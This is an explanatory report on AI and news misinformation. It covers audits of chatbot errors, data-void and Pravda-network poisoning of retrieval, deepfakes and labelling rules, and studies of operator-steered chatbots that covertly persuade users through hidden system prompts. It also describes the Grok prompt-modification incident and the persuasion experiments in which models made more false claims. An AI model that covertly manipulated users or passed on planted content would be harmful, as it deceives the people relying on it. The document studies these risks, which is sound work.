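Claimants who receive such a letter might ask a chatbot how long they have to appeal. The chatbot might confuse two benefits and answer 60 days when the law allows 30. It might also repeat wrong advice from a website that a company selling "appeal services" built to target this question. Other claimants might not ask because they have seen a fabricated video in which the minister announces a halt to appeals. In each case the claimant misses the deadline, but the remedies differ. The developer can reduce the chatbot's errors and try to filter out planted pages, but has no influence over a video that someone made with another company's software.

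### Errors an assistant makes by itself

An LLM writes an answer piece by piece, each time choosing words that are likely to come next in text like its training data. When a fact appears in thousands of documents, the likely words are usually the true ones. When few documents mention a detail, such as a date, a wrong answer may be as likely as the right one and read just as well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that developers encourage models to guess by grading them on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

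Training data also stops at some date, so assistants search the web to answer questions about the news. The software turns the question into search queries, fetches some of the results, and passes text from them to the model, which writes an answer and attaches links. This process, called *retrieval*, supplies newer facts but can also introduce errors. The software may fetch an outdated page, the model may blend two reports into one, and a link may lead to a page that doesn't support the answer.

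*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest tests of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put a shared set of 30 questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists rated the 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them, and found at least one significant issue in 45%. The most common issues were with sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

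The journalists rated an issue "significant" if it materially affected the quality they were reviewing. For accuracy, this meant errors that the EBU says "could materially mislead the reader". They rated smaller problems as "some issues", and 81% of answers had a problem of either kind. Significant sourcing issues included claims that the linked page did not support and answers with no direct source, so an entirely true answer without a link could count towards the 45%. The headline of the press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), sounds worse than what the journalists measured.

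One assistant also raised the average considerably:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%. Yet Gemini had the fewest answers with serious factual errors if misquotations are excluded, as they are in the last column. Its main problem was sourcing. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a satirical radio segment as serious reporting and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of them.

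Error rates also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters did not choose questions to provoke errors, and they lifted the technical blocks that normally keep AI companies off their sites. But they asked each assistant to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which most users wouldn't do. The broadcasters' journalists were also judging products that compete with their employers for audiences, and nobody rated ordinary search results or news articles in the same way. The study therefore shows that errors were common, but not whether people would have been better informed by other sources.

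The answers date from May and June 2025, and the companies have since replaced most of the models. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen by then, from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The EBU said it wanted to repeat the research regularly, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results in July 2026.

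Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a newer audit, in which the evaluator Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. The 36% includes small errors, which the EBU's 20% for accuracy leaves out. Counting them raises the EBU figure to about 48%. The two studies used different questions and assistants, so the lower figure doesn't prove that chatbots have improved, but it gives no reason to think they have become worse. The 90% figure combines such different failings that it is hard to interpret.

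Many people read AI answers without choosing to, because Google puts summaries called AI Overviews above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examined the results of 55,393 popular searches run in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all the searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The study split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages it cited. Those pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not mention another 7.0%. Claims that the cited pages don't mention may still be true, so the combined 11% is not an error rate. The cited sites were more credible on average than the ordinary results on the same page, but overviews with more credible sources were not noticeably more faithful to those sources.

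Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context, and so lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. Errors can also damage the source they misreport. Apple suspended its AI-written news alerts in January 2025 after the BBC complained about false notifications that carried its name.

Assistants now attempt almost every question, which makes errors more likely to reach someone. In the EBU study, they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, tests leading chatbots with questions about false claims. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, they repeated the claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero. The drop in refusals explains about half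 of the increase. In 2024 the chatbots repeated a false claim in 18 of every 69 questions they answered, so the rate per answer rose from 26% to 35%.

### Who gets news from chatbots

Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% of respondents in 2025 to 10% in 2026 in the Digital News Report, a large international survey. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of that report, reports that only 1% call AI their main source of news. Use is highest among the young and people who already follow the news closely. Most users who get a false claim from a chatbot can therefore come across a correct version elsewhere, though they may not recognise it as a correction.

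Only 20% of respondents trust news from chatbots, but the figure is 44% among people who use them and 17% among those who don't. People who trust chatbots are more likely to start using them, so the gap doesn't show that use creates trust or that users have found the answers accurate.

Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents say they always or often click through from an AI answer to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. These shares are of all respondents, including the large majority who never use a chatbot for news. Only 9% use one for news, so roughly four in nine chatbot news users say they always or often click through. Among these users, 42% ask follow-up questions.

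When readers don't open a link, they leave the claim unchecked, and publishers worry about the visitors they lose. The figure of four in nine is probably too high, because people tend to overstate how careful they are. In the experiment described earlier that offered links to sources, most participants never opened one. A third of chatbot news users also ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable, so they use it to evaluate other sources as well as to get news.

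### Claims planted for an assistant to find

Anyone who wants assistants to repeat a claim can try to influence either their training data or their search results. Researchers call it *LLM grooming* when someone floods the web with articles in the hope that developers will collect them for training. This is slow and uncertain, because developers train new models only from time to time and filter what they collect. A page meant to appear in an assistant's search results can work much sooner, because the assistant can fetch it as soon as a search engine lists it.

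Planted pages are most likely to succeed in a *data void*, a subject on which the web has little or no reliable information. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, give the example of a seller who invents a name for a food supplement, publishes the only pages about it and recommends it to parents on a forum. When a parent asks an assistant whether the supplement is safe for children, the assistant searches for the name, finds only the seller's pages and summarises them. The parent might have noticed on an ordinary results page that the results were few and looked odd, but the assistant's fluent answer hides both signs.

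To measure the risk, Guerra and colleagues found or created 56 data voids, published one page for each and questioned three assistants about them. 31% of the answers used content from the planted pages or linked to them. Only 26.8% of those answers included a warning, so about 22% of all answers passed on planted content without one. Sceptical questions helped only slightly.

These rates apply only to people who ask about the planted subject. If 100 questions in a million concerned the supplement, about 22 people would receive an unmarked answer that relied on the seller's page. Planting is therefore more useful to someone who can also get people to search for a particular name, such as a fraudster on a parents' forum, than to someone who wants to change a whole country's beliefs.

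The best-known large-scale attempt is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model whose developers removed the network from their training data, puts its output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024 from more than 190 sites. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The articles hardly seem to be written for people, so investigators suspect that they are meant for AI systems.

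In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. A month later, Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found a much lower rate. They asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin claims, repeating each from different accounts in Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 called the claims unverified or tied them to disinformation, but about a third presented them as one side of "conflicting reports".

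Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and for including in its count some answers that identified a claim as disinformation. Their own audit is small. With 416 answers to 13 questions, it is a better measure of how consistent chatbots are than of how they treat Russian propaganda in general. Even so, almost all the citations of the Pravda network came in answers to questions about very specific stories that no reliable outlet had covered. If the network had influenced the models' training, its claims should also have appeared in answers to broader questions.

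They conclude that gaps in reliable information are the main danger, and that exaggerating Russia's success can help its propagandists justify their budgets. Lawfare disagrees in part and attributes some failures to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. The two explanations are compatible, because Guerra and colleagues showed that a publisher can exploit a gap with a single page, and the same publisher may also have created the gap.

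Reliable coverage of a false story seems to help AI assistants reject it, however the story was planted. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. Fact-checkers may choose the stories that are easiest to disprove, which would account for some of the difference.

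In July 2026, NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted, using a neutral and a leading question about each. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel adds that the chatbots left a story entirely unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while 18 of 120 search pages (15%) had only false information among their relevant links.

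That comparison makes both tools look better than they are in practice. A search page passed if it contained one good link, even one that few people would open, and a chatbot passed if it raised any doubt. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that imitated the magazine. The assistant mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. AI summaries above search results left false stories unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did.

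NPR asked its questions in English, and the results may be worse in other languages. It cites a study in *Nature* which found that models described China's government and leaders more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese. Where a government controls the press, it also controls much of the text available for training and retrieval. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (September 2026) reported that state outlets still appear in chatbots' answers. A citation alone doesn't show that an assistant endorsed the outlet's claims, as the Pravda results illustrate.

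### When AI corrects false beliefs

Assistants can also talk people out of false beliefs. The best evidence concerns conspiracy theories, which psychologists had long considered very hard to shift. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this with 2,190 Americans in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024). Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A chatbot then countered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated topic with it.

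Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction persisted two months later. About a quarter of those who had believed their theory no longer leaned towards it after the conversation. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 99.2% true and none false.

The chatbot's likely advantage over a leaflet or a patient relative was that it could respond specifically to the evidence each believer considered strongest. But the researchers had instructed it to argue against the theory, and a chatbot with other instructions can argue for one. The participants had also agreed to join a study, and committed believers may be less willing to start such a conversation on their own.

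A chatbot can correct someone's belief about one news story without improving their ability to judge the next. In *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Conner-Simons describes an experiment at the MIT Media Lab in which 67 people judged news headlines with accompanying images over four weeks. In sessions with a chatbot, they were 21% more accurate at spotting fake news. By the fourth week, however, their accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter thought they were getting better even as their performance declined.

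The researchers, led by Anku Rani and Valdemar Danry, classed one-fifth of the participants as "Dependency Developers", who moved from judging for themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. One participant said the chatbots had stressed checking several sources but "didn't teach me much about exploring the context of the images themselves". Conversations in which the AI asked guiding questions were slower at first but were associated with better independent judgment later, a result similar to that of the hints-only tutor in the school mathematics experiment.

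The MIT result is weaker evidence than the conspiracy experiment. The researchers measured the decline by comparing people with their own earlier scores, so boredom or harder items in later weeks could explain part of it. They also had only about 50 verified news items to work with. Any loss of skill matters most for breaking news, when the chatbot may have no reliable reports to draw on and people most need their own judgment.

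### Fabricated images, voices and video

*Deepfakes* are AI-made recordings or images that falsely show a person saying or doing something. They can spread false information even when AI assistants make no mistakes. Someone feeds samples of a voice or face into a generator, adds a script and posts the result. Şimşek (2026) points out in *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* that such fakes have become cheap to produce, while verification still takes skilled people and time. Some use cloned newsreaders' voices to imitate broadcasters, so a successful fake also harms the outlet it imitates.

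Most public worry has been about elections. Two days before Slovakia voted in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which the leader of Progressive Slovakia seemed to discuss rigging the result. The party came second. De Nadal and Jančárik argued in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024) that nobody had shown that the recording decided the election, and that voters' existing distrust helped explain why some believed it. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received calls in a copy of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote in the state's primary, which he still won. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, which she won easily.

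Counts of AI-generated misinformation suggest that deepfakes had limited influence in 2024, when around half the world's population lived in countries with national elections. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found no intent to deceive in half of its cases. In many of the others, someone could have cheaply made equally misleading content without AI. But these counts include only what fact-checkers or journalists noticed, and neither sees most private messages.

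The tools for fabricating media have improved since 2024, and some campaigns use them openly. In October 2025, the Republican committee for US Senate races released an AI-generated video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, with a small label disclosing that it was AI-generated. He had really said the words to a reporter, but his delivery and expression in the video were fabricated. Researchers have had only weeks to study the US midterm elections of November 2026, so the reassuring evidence still comes mainly from the cruder fakes of 2024.

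Simon, Altay and Mercier give a more general reason for doubt in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). False stories were already plentiful before generative AI, and most people ignored them. The people who read and share them mainly want material that fits what they already think, and a crude meme or an old photograph with a new caption is enough for them. More supply will therefore have little effect unless demand rises or someone finds a way to reach new audiences. Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of the Twitter users they tracked during the 2016 US election accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources.

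The way content is distributed can matter a great deal even without convincing fakes. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for one candidate. The main concern was who had promoted his videos and how, and deepfakes played little part.

The argument applies less well where a fake doesn't need a willing audience. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fabricated versions of senior colleagues. The fraudsters had to convince only one person, who had good reason to follow a manager's instructions. Retrieval is another exception, because an assistant can find a planted article that almost no person would have looked for and pass it on to someone who asked a sincere question.

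### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also help dishonest people dismiss real evidence as fake, a benefit that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the *liar's dividend*. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated, although thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it.

The "liar's dividend" is the benefit people get from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. It grows as fakes become common, even if no viewer believes any particular fake. Suppose a viewer can't tell real clips from fabricated ones and knows that 2% of political clips are fake. The viewer can be 98% confident that a new clip is real. If the share of fakes rises to 30%, that confidence should fall to 70%, even for real clips. The viewer is reasoning correctly, but a politician caught on camera can now more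 believably claim that the clip is fake.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested such excuses on more than 15,000 Americans for *The Liar's Dividend*. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, and some then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. The false denial won back some support when people had only read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen a video. The researchers collected their data before realistic AI video was widely available, and people who have since watched many convincing fakes may find the same denial easier to accept.

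### Labels and provenance

Labelling is the most common remedy for fabricated media. A *visible label* marks an image or recording as AI-generated. A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in the content that software can detect. *Provenance* records accompany the file and list the camera or program that produced it and the edits that followed. A digital signature reveals any later changes to the record.

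Watermarks and provenance records can both fail after a file's creator shares it. Cropping or compression may weaken a watermark, and many platforms remove the provenance record when someone uploads a file. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight platforms. Only YouTube indicated to viewers that the video was artificial, and it did so in the description. People who want to deceive can also use a generator that adds no watermark or record, such as a model they run on their own computers.

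Another limitation of visible labels is that they show how content was made, while most viewers need to know whether it is true. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in both true and false headlines. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. A charity that used AI to translate accurate health advice would lose credibility, while a real photograph with a false caption would carry no label.

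Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that supply chatbots must now make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Companies that supply AI content generators must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though the rules are lighter for clearly artistic or satirical work. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

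These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's November 2025 amendments proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks. Four months is too short to judge whether the rules have reduced deception. The rules bind companies and professional users within reach of European regulators, so they don't cover an anonymous person who fabricates a recording two days before a vote. The article also doesn't require an assistant's answers to be accurate, so a chatbot that gives the wrong appeal deadline can still comply.

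Provenance may be more useful for proving that real material is real. A journalist whose camera signs each photograph can show when it was taken and that nobody has altered it since, which makes it harder to falsely claim that the photograph is fake. But most witnesses to an important event will be using ordinary phones, many of which don't sign what they record. If viewers come to expect a signature, they may doubt genuine footage that lacks one.

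## Deliberate persuasion by AI systems

A chatbot's *operator*, the company or agency that runs it, can deliberately steer it to manipulate users. For example, a benefits agency could tell its chatbot to discourage appeals and never mention that a free adviser is available. This manipulation involves no error by the chatbot and nothing planted by an outsider, and no signature or label would reveal the agency's instructions.

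### How an operator can steer a chatbot

The easiest way for an operator to slant an assistant's answers is to edit the *system prompt*, a set of instructions placed ahead of every conversation that users don't normally see. Adding one sentence can change the answers that millions of people get that same day. An operator can also train the model further to favour certain conclusions, which leaves no written instruction for anyone to find, or influence which sources the assistant retrieves.

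A pilot experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) combined two of these methods. Whenever a user brought up social media, the chatbot followed a hidden instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health, word its web searches to find supporting evidence, and feature the sources that agreed. Users saw a friendly answer with links, and they could have opened every link without learning what the search had left out.

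A much cruder attempt came in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. According to IT-Online, xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation on 14 May, directing Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). After the May incident, the company promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its review process and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

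People noticed because the claims had nothing to do with their questions, and because Grok answers publicly on the social network X, where anyone could compare its replies. They would probably have taken longer to notice an instruction that applied only to private conversations about South Africa. Published prompts would help expose such an instruction, but they don't show how an operator trained the model or chose its sources. Outsiders also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

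### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Steering a chatbot's answers is only useful to an operator if the answers change people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments on this, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They collected nearly 77,000 responses from UK adults, using 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

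The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues report that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. An earlier, smaller study by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, so the advantage of conversation may depend on the model and how people use it.

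Hackenburg and colleagues then varied the chatbot itself. One of their training methods used a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift the user's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. Another method trained the chatbot to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations. The researchers also tried eight instructions. One was "Be as persuasive as you can", and others told the chatbot to tell stories, appeal to the user's moral values, or supply as many facts as possible.

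| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to supply facts, compared with the plain instruction | +2.3 | −16 (newer GPT-4o, compared with other instructions) |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Varied |
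| Personal information about the user | +0.4 | Not reported |
| Training on successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

Instructing models to supply facts raised their persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a 27% gain. The largest gain the paper reports from training methods is 51%. Using a reward model raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government therefore doesn't need the best model, or a large company's permission, to run a persuasive chatbot.

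Personalization made little difference to persuasion, despite widespread worry about AI that tailors its arguments to each voter. Some versions of the chatbot were given the participant's age, gender, party and reasons for their view, but no method of using this information increased persuasion by more than one point. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from tailoring. Both teams tested tailoring within a study, so neither result covers an assistant that has years of information about its user.

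### More claims, and more false ones

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions they tested. An automated check of 466,769 claims, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% as accurate. But the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. For example, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to supply facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

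The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points. Versions with these settings made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average version made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A user would therefore read about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation with the most persuasive versions, compared with about 0.9 with the average version.

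The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, a senior author on the study, said that a chatbot which runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws". If so, an operator with a well-supported case could persuade people without misleading them, and accuracy would suffer most when the case was weak. Operators still have little reason to make sure claims are accurate, because false claims seem to work about as well as true ones.

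Rand also worked on voter experiments that Lin and colleagues published the same week. Before the 2024 election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point preference scale after about six minutes. This doesn't mean that 3.9% of them changed their vote. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had instructed every chatbot to stick to facts. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

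### AI against skilled human persuaders

A persuasive chatbot matters more if it outdoes the salespeople and campaigners that people have always dealt with. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched participants with either an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

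| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The last row compares them only with the AI in their own study, which had led them by 6.0 points before coaching. The debaters' own improvement was too small to rule out chance.

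AI lost its lead and did exactly as well as coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to about the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. Under these limits, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The researchers conclude that AI is more persuasive because it delivers more information. The comparison supports them, but the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters seem to have made only about five per conversation and still tied with an AI that made 12.

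The accuracy of a persuader's claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so people talking to AI could end up better or worse informed.

In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The experiment measured actual donations, though giving away part of a small bonus is easier than signing up for a monthly payment. The canvassers also had to type, and most of them had not learned to canvass that way.

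Most of the effect on opinions faded. The researchers had 2,782 participants rate the issues again 5 to 10 months after the political conversations. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later. One conversation with AI can therefore have a small effect on opinions months later, but a campaign would benefit most from holding the conversation shortly before the vote.

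### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political issue or a charity. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no such conversation. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot has to find its own opportunities. They built an assistant with web search, voice and image features, and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used the assistant for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

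- 1,422 people used an assistant that covertly argued against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- 1,106 people used the unmodified assistant.
- 632 people used the unmodified assistant and, at the end of the study, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

For eight weeks, the covert instruction directed the assistant to add a sentence or two about basic income to conversations about jobs, money, taxes or automation, where this fitted naturally and at most once per conversation. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it and it comes up easily. They also paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

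Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen the assistant mention basic income. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
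|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

In a group of 100 people, the covert effect would move an average person from 50th place to about 51st, and the overt effect would move them to about 64th. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect ran from roughly zero to 0.069 SD, so the experiment barely distinguishes it from no effect. The estimated one-point change in votes could easily be due to chance.

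### Why the covert effect was so small

An obvious explanation is that many people never received the message. If a passing mention worked as well as a full conversation, the effect on the whole group would have been

$$0.60 \times 0.36 \approx 0.22 \text{ SD}$$

The measured effect was less than a sixth of that. We can also work backwards. If the assistant influenced only people who encountered the topic, its effect on each of them was

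$$\frac{0.034}{0.60} \approx 0.06 \text{ SD}$$

Velez and colleagues calculate an effect of 0.068 SD when they count only people with whom the assistant argued its assigned side. Both this figure and the one for all participants are far below the overt conversation's 0.36 SD. Across all participants, the overt conversation was about ten times as effective as the covert argument. A factor of about 1.7 arises because some people never received the covert argument, and the remaining factor of about 6 because it had a smaller effect on those who did.

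Several factors probably explain this. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat, and the user had usually asked about something else. When the assistant argued against basic income, it often acknowledged the benefits first. A passing remark also has little room for the factual claims that made chatbots persuasive in the survey experiments.

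Fading seems to explain part of the remaining gap, because the researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while a covert mention might be weeks old. Among people who had a suitable conversation within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, or about 0.14 SD for each person the assistant argued with. These people weren't a random selection, so the figure is only suggestive. As a rough check, we can assume that the overt effect would shrink to 40% of its initial size within a month, as it did in the 2025 experiments. It would then be 0.14 SD, still about twice the 0.068 SD for covert exposure.

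The social media pilot suggests that a hidden instruction can work reasonably well once the user is already discussing the subject, and that secrecy itself was not the main obstacle. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that either covertly praised it or gave a balanced account. The covert praise moved opinion by 0.17 SD, about half as much as the overt conversation about basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later, and by the end of the main experiment it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant.

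Velez and colleagues argue that a company could strengthen covert persuasion only by raising politics more often or arguing harder, and that users would then notice. The covert group did rate the assistant as more biased and more intent on persuading them, but only by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and they were only slightly less willing to keep using it. They trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, although payment may have kept them using it. A company might well accept that much dissatisfaction if it had a strong interest in the outcome.

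### What the field experiment leaves open

The researchers expect smaller effects on issues where people have firm views, such as abortion. Those issues also come up less often. Abortion appeared in 0.04% of the conversations, compared with 1.8% for economic problems. A company could instead slant its assistant slightly on every subject, which would reach more users but give outsiders more chances to notice. It could also use further training or biased sources, which the main experiment didn't test.

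**Years of use.** Opinion showed no clear upward trend over the eight weeks. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings had an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for those with the fewest openings, and were no more persuaded. But a regular user might have hundreds of such conversations over several years. If every eight weeks added 0.034 SD and nothing faded, the effect would reach 0.22 SD in a year. If only a fifth of the accumulated effect survived each eight-week period, it would level off at about 0.04 SD. We can't tell from the experiment which is closer. Velez and colleagues cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small.

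**Close votes.** If the one-point change in votes is real and 30% of voters use the same slanted chatbot, 0.3% of the electorate would switch sides, changing the margin by 0.6 percentage points. That could decide only a very close election. The true figure would probably be lower, because everyone in the experiment heard arguments against their existing view, while a company promoting one side could gain votes only from users who don't already agree. Confirming an effect of this size would take a very large study.

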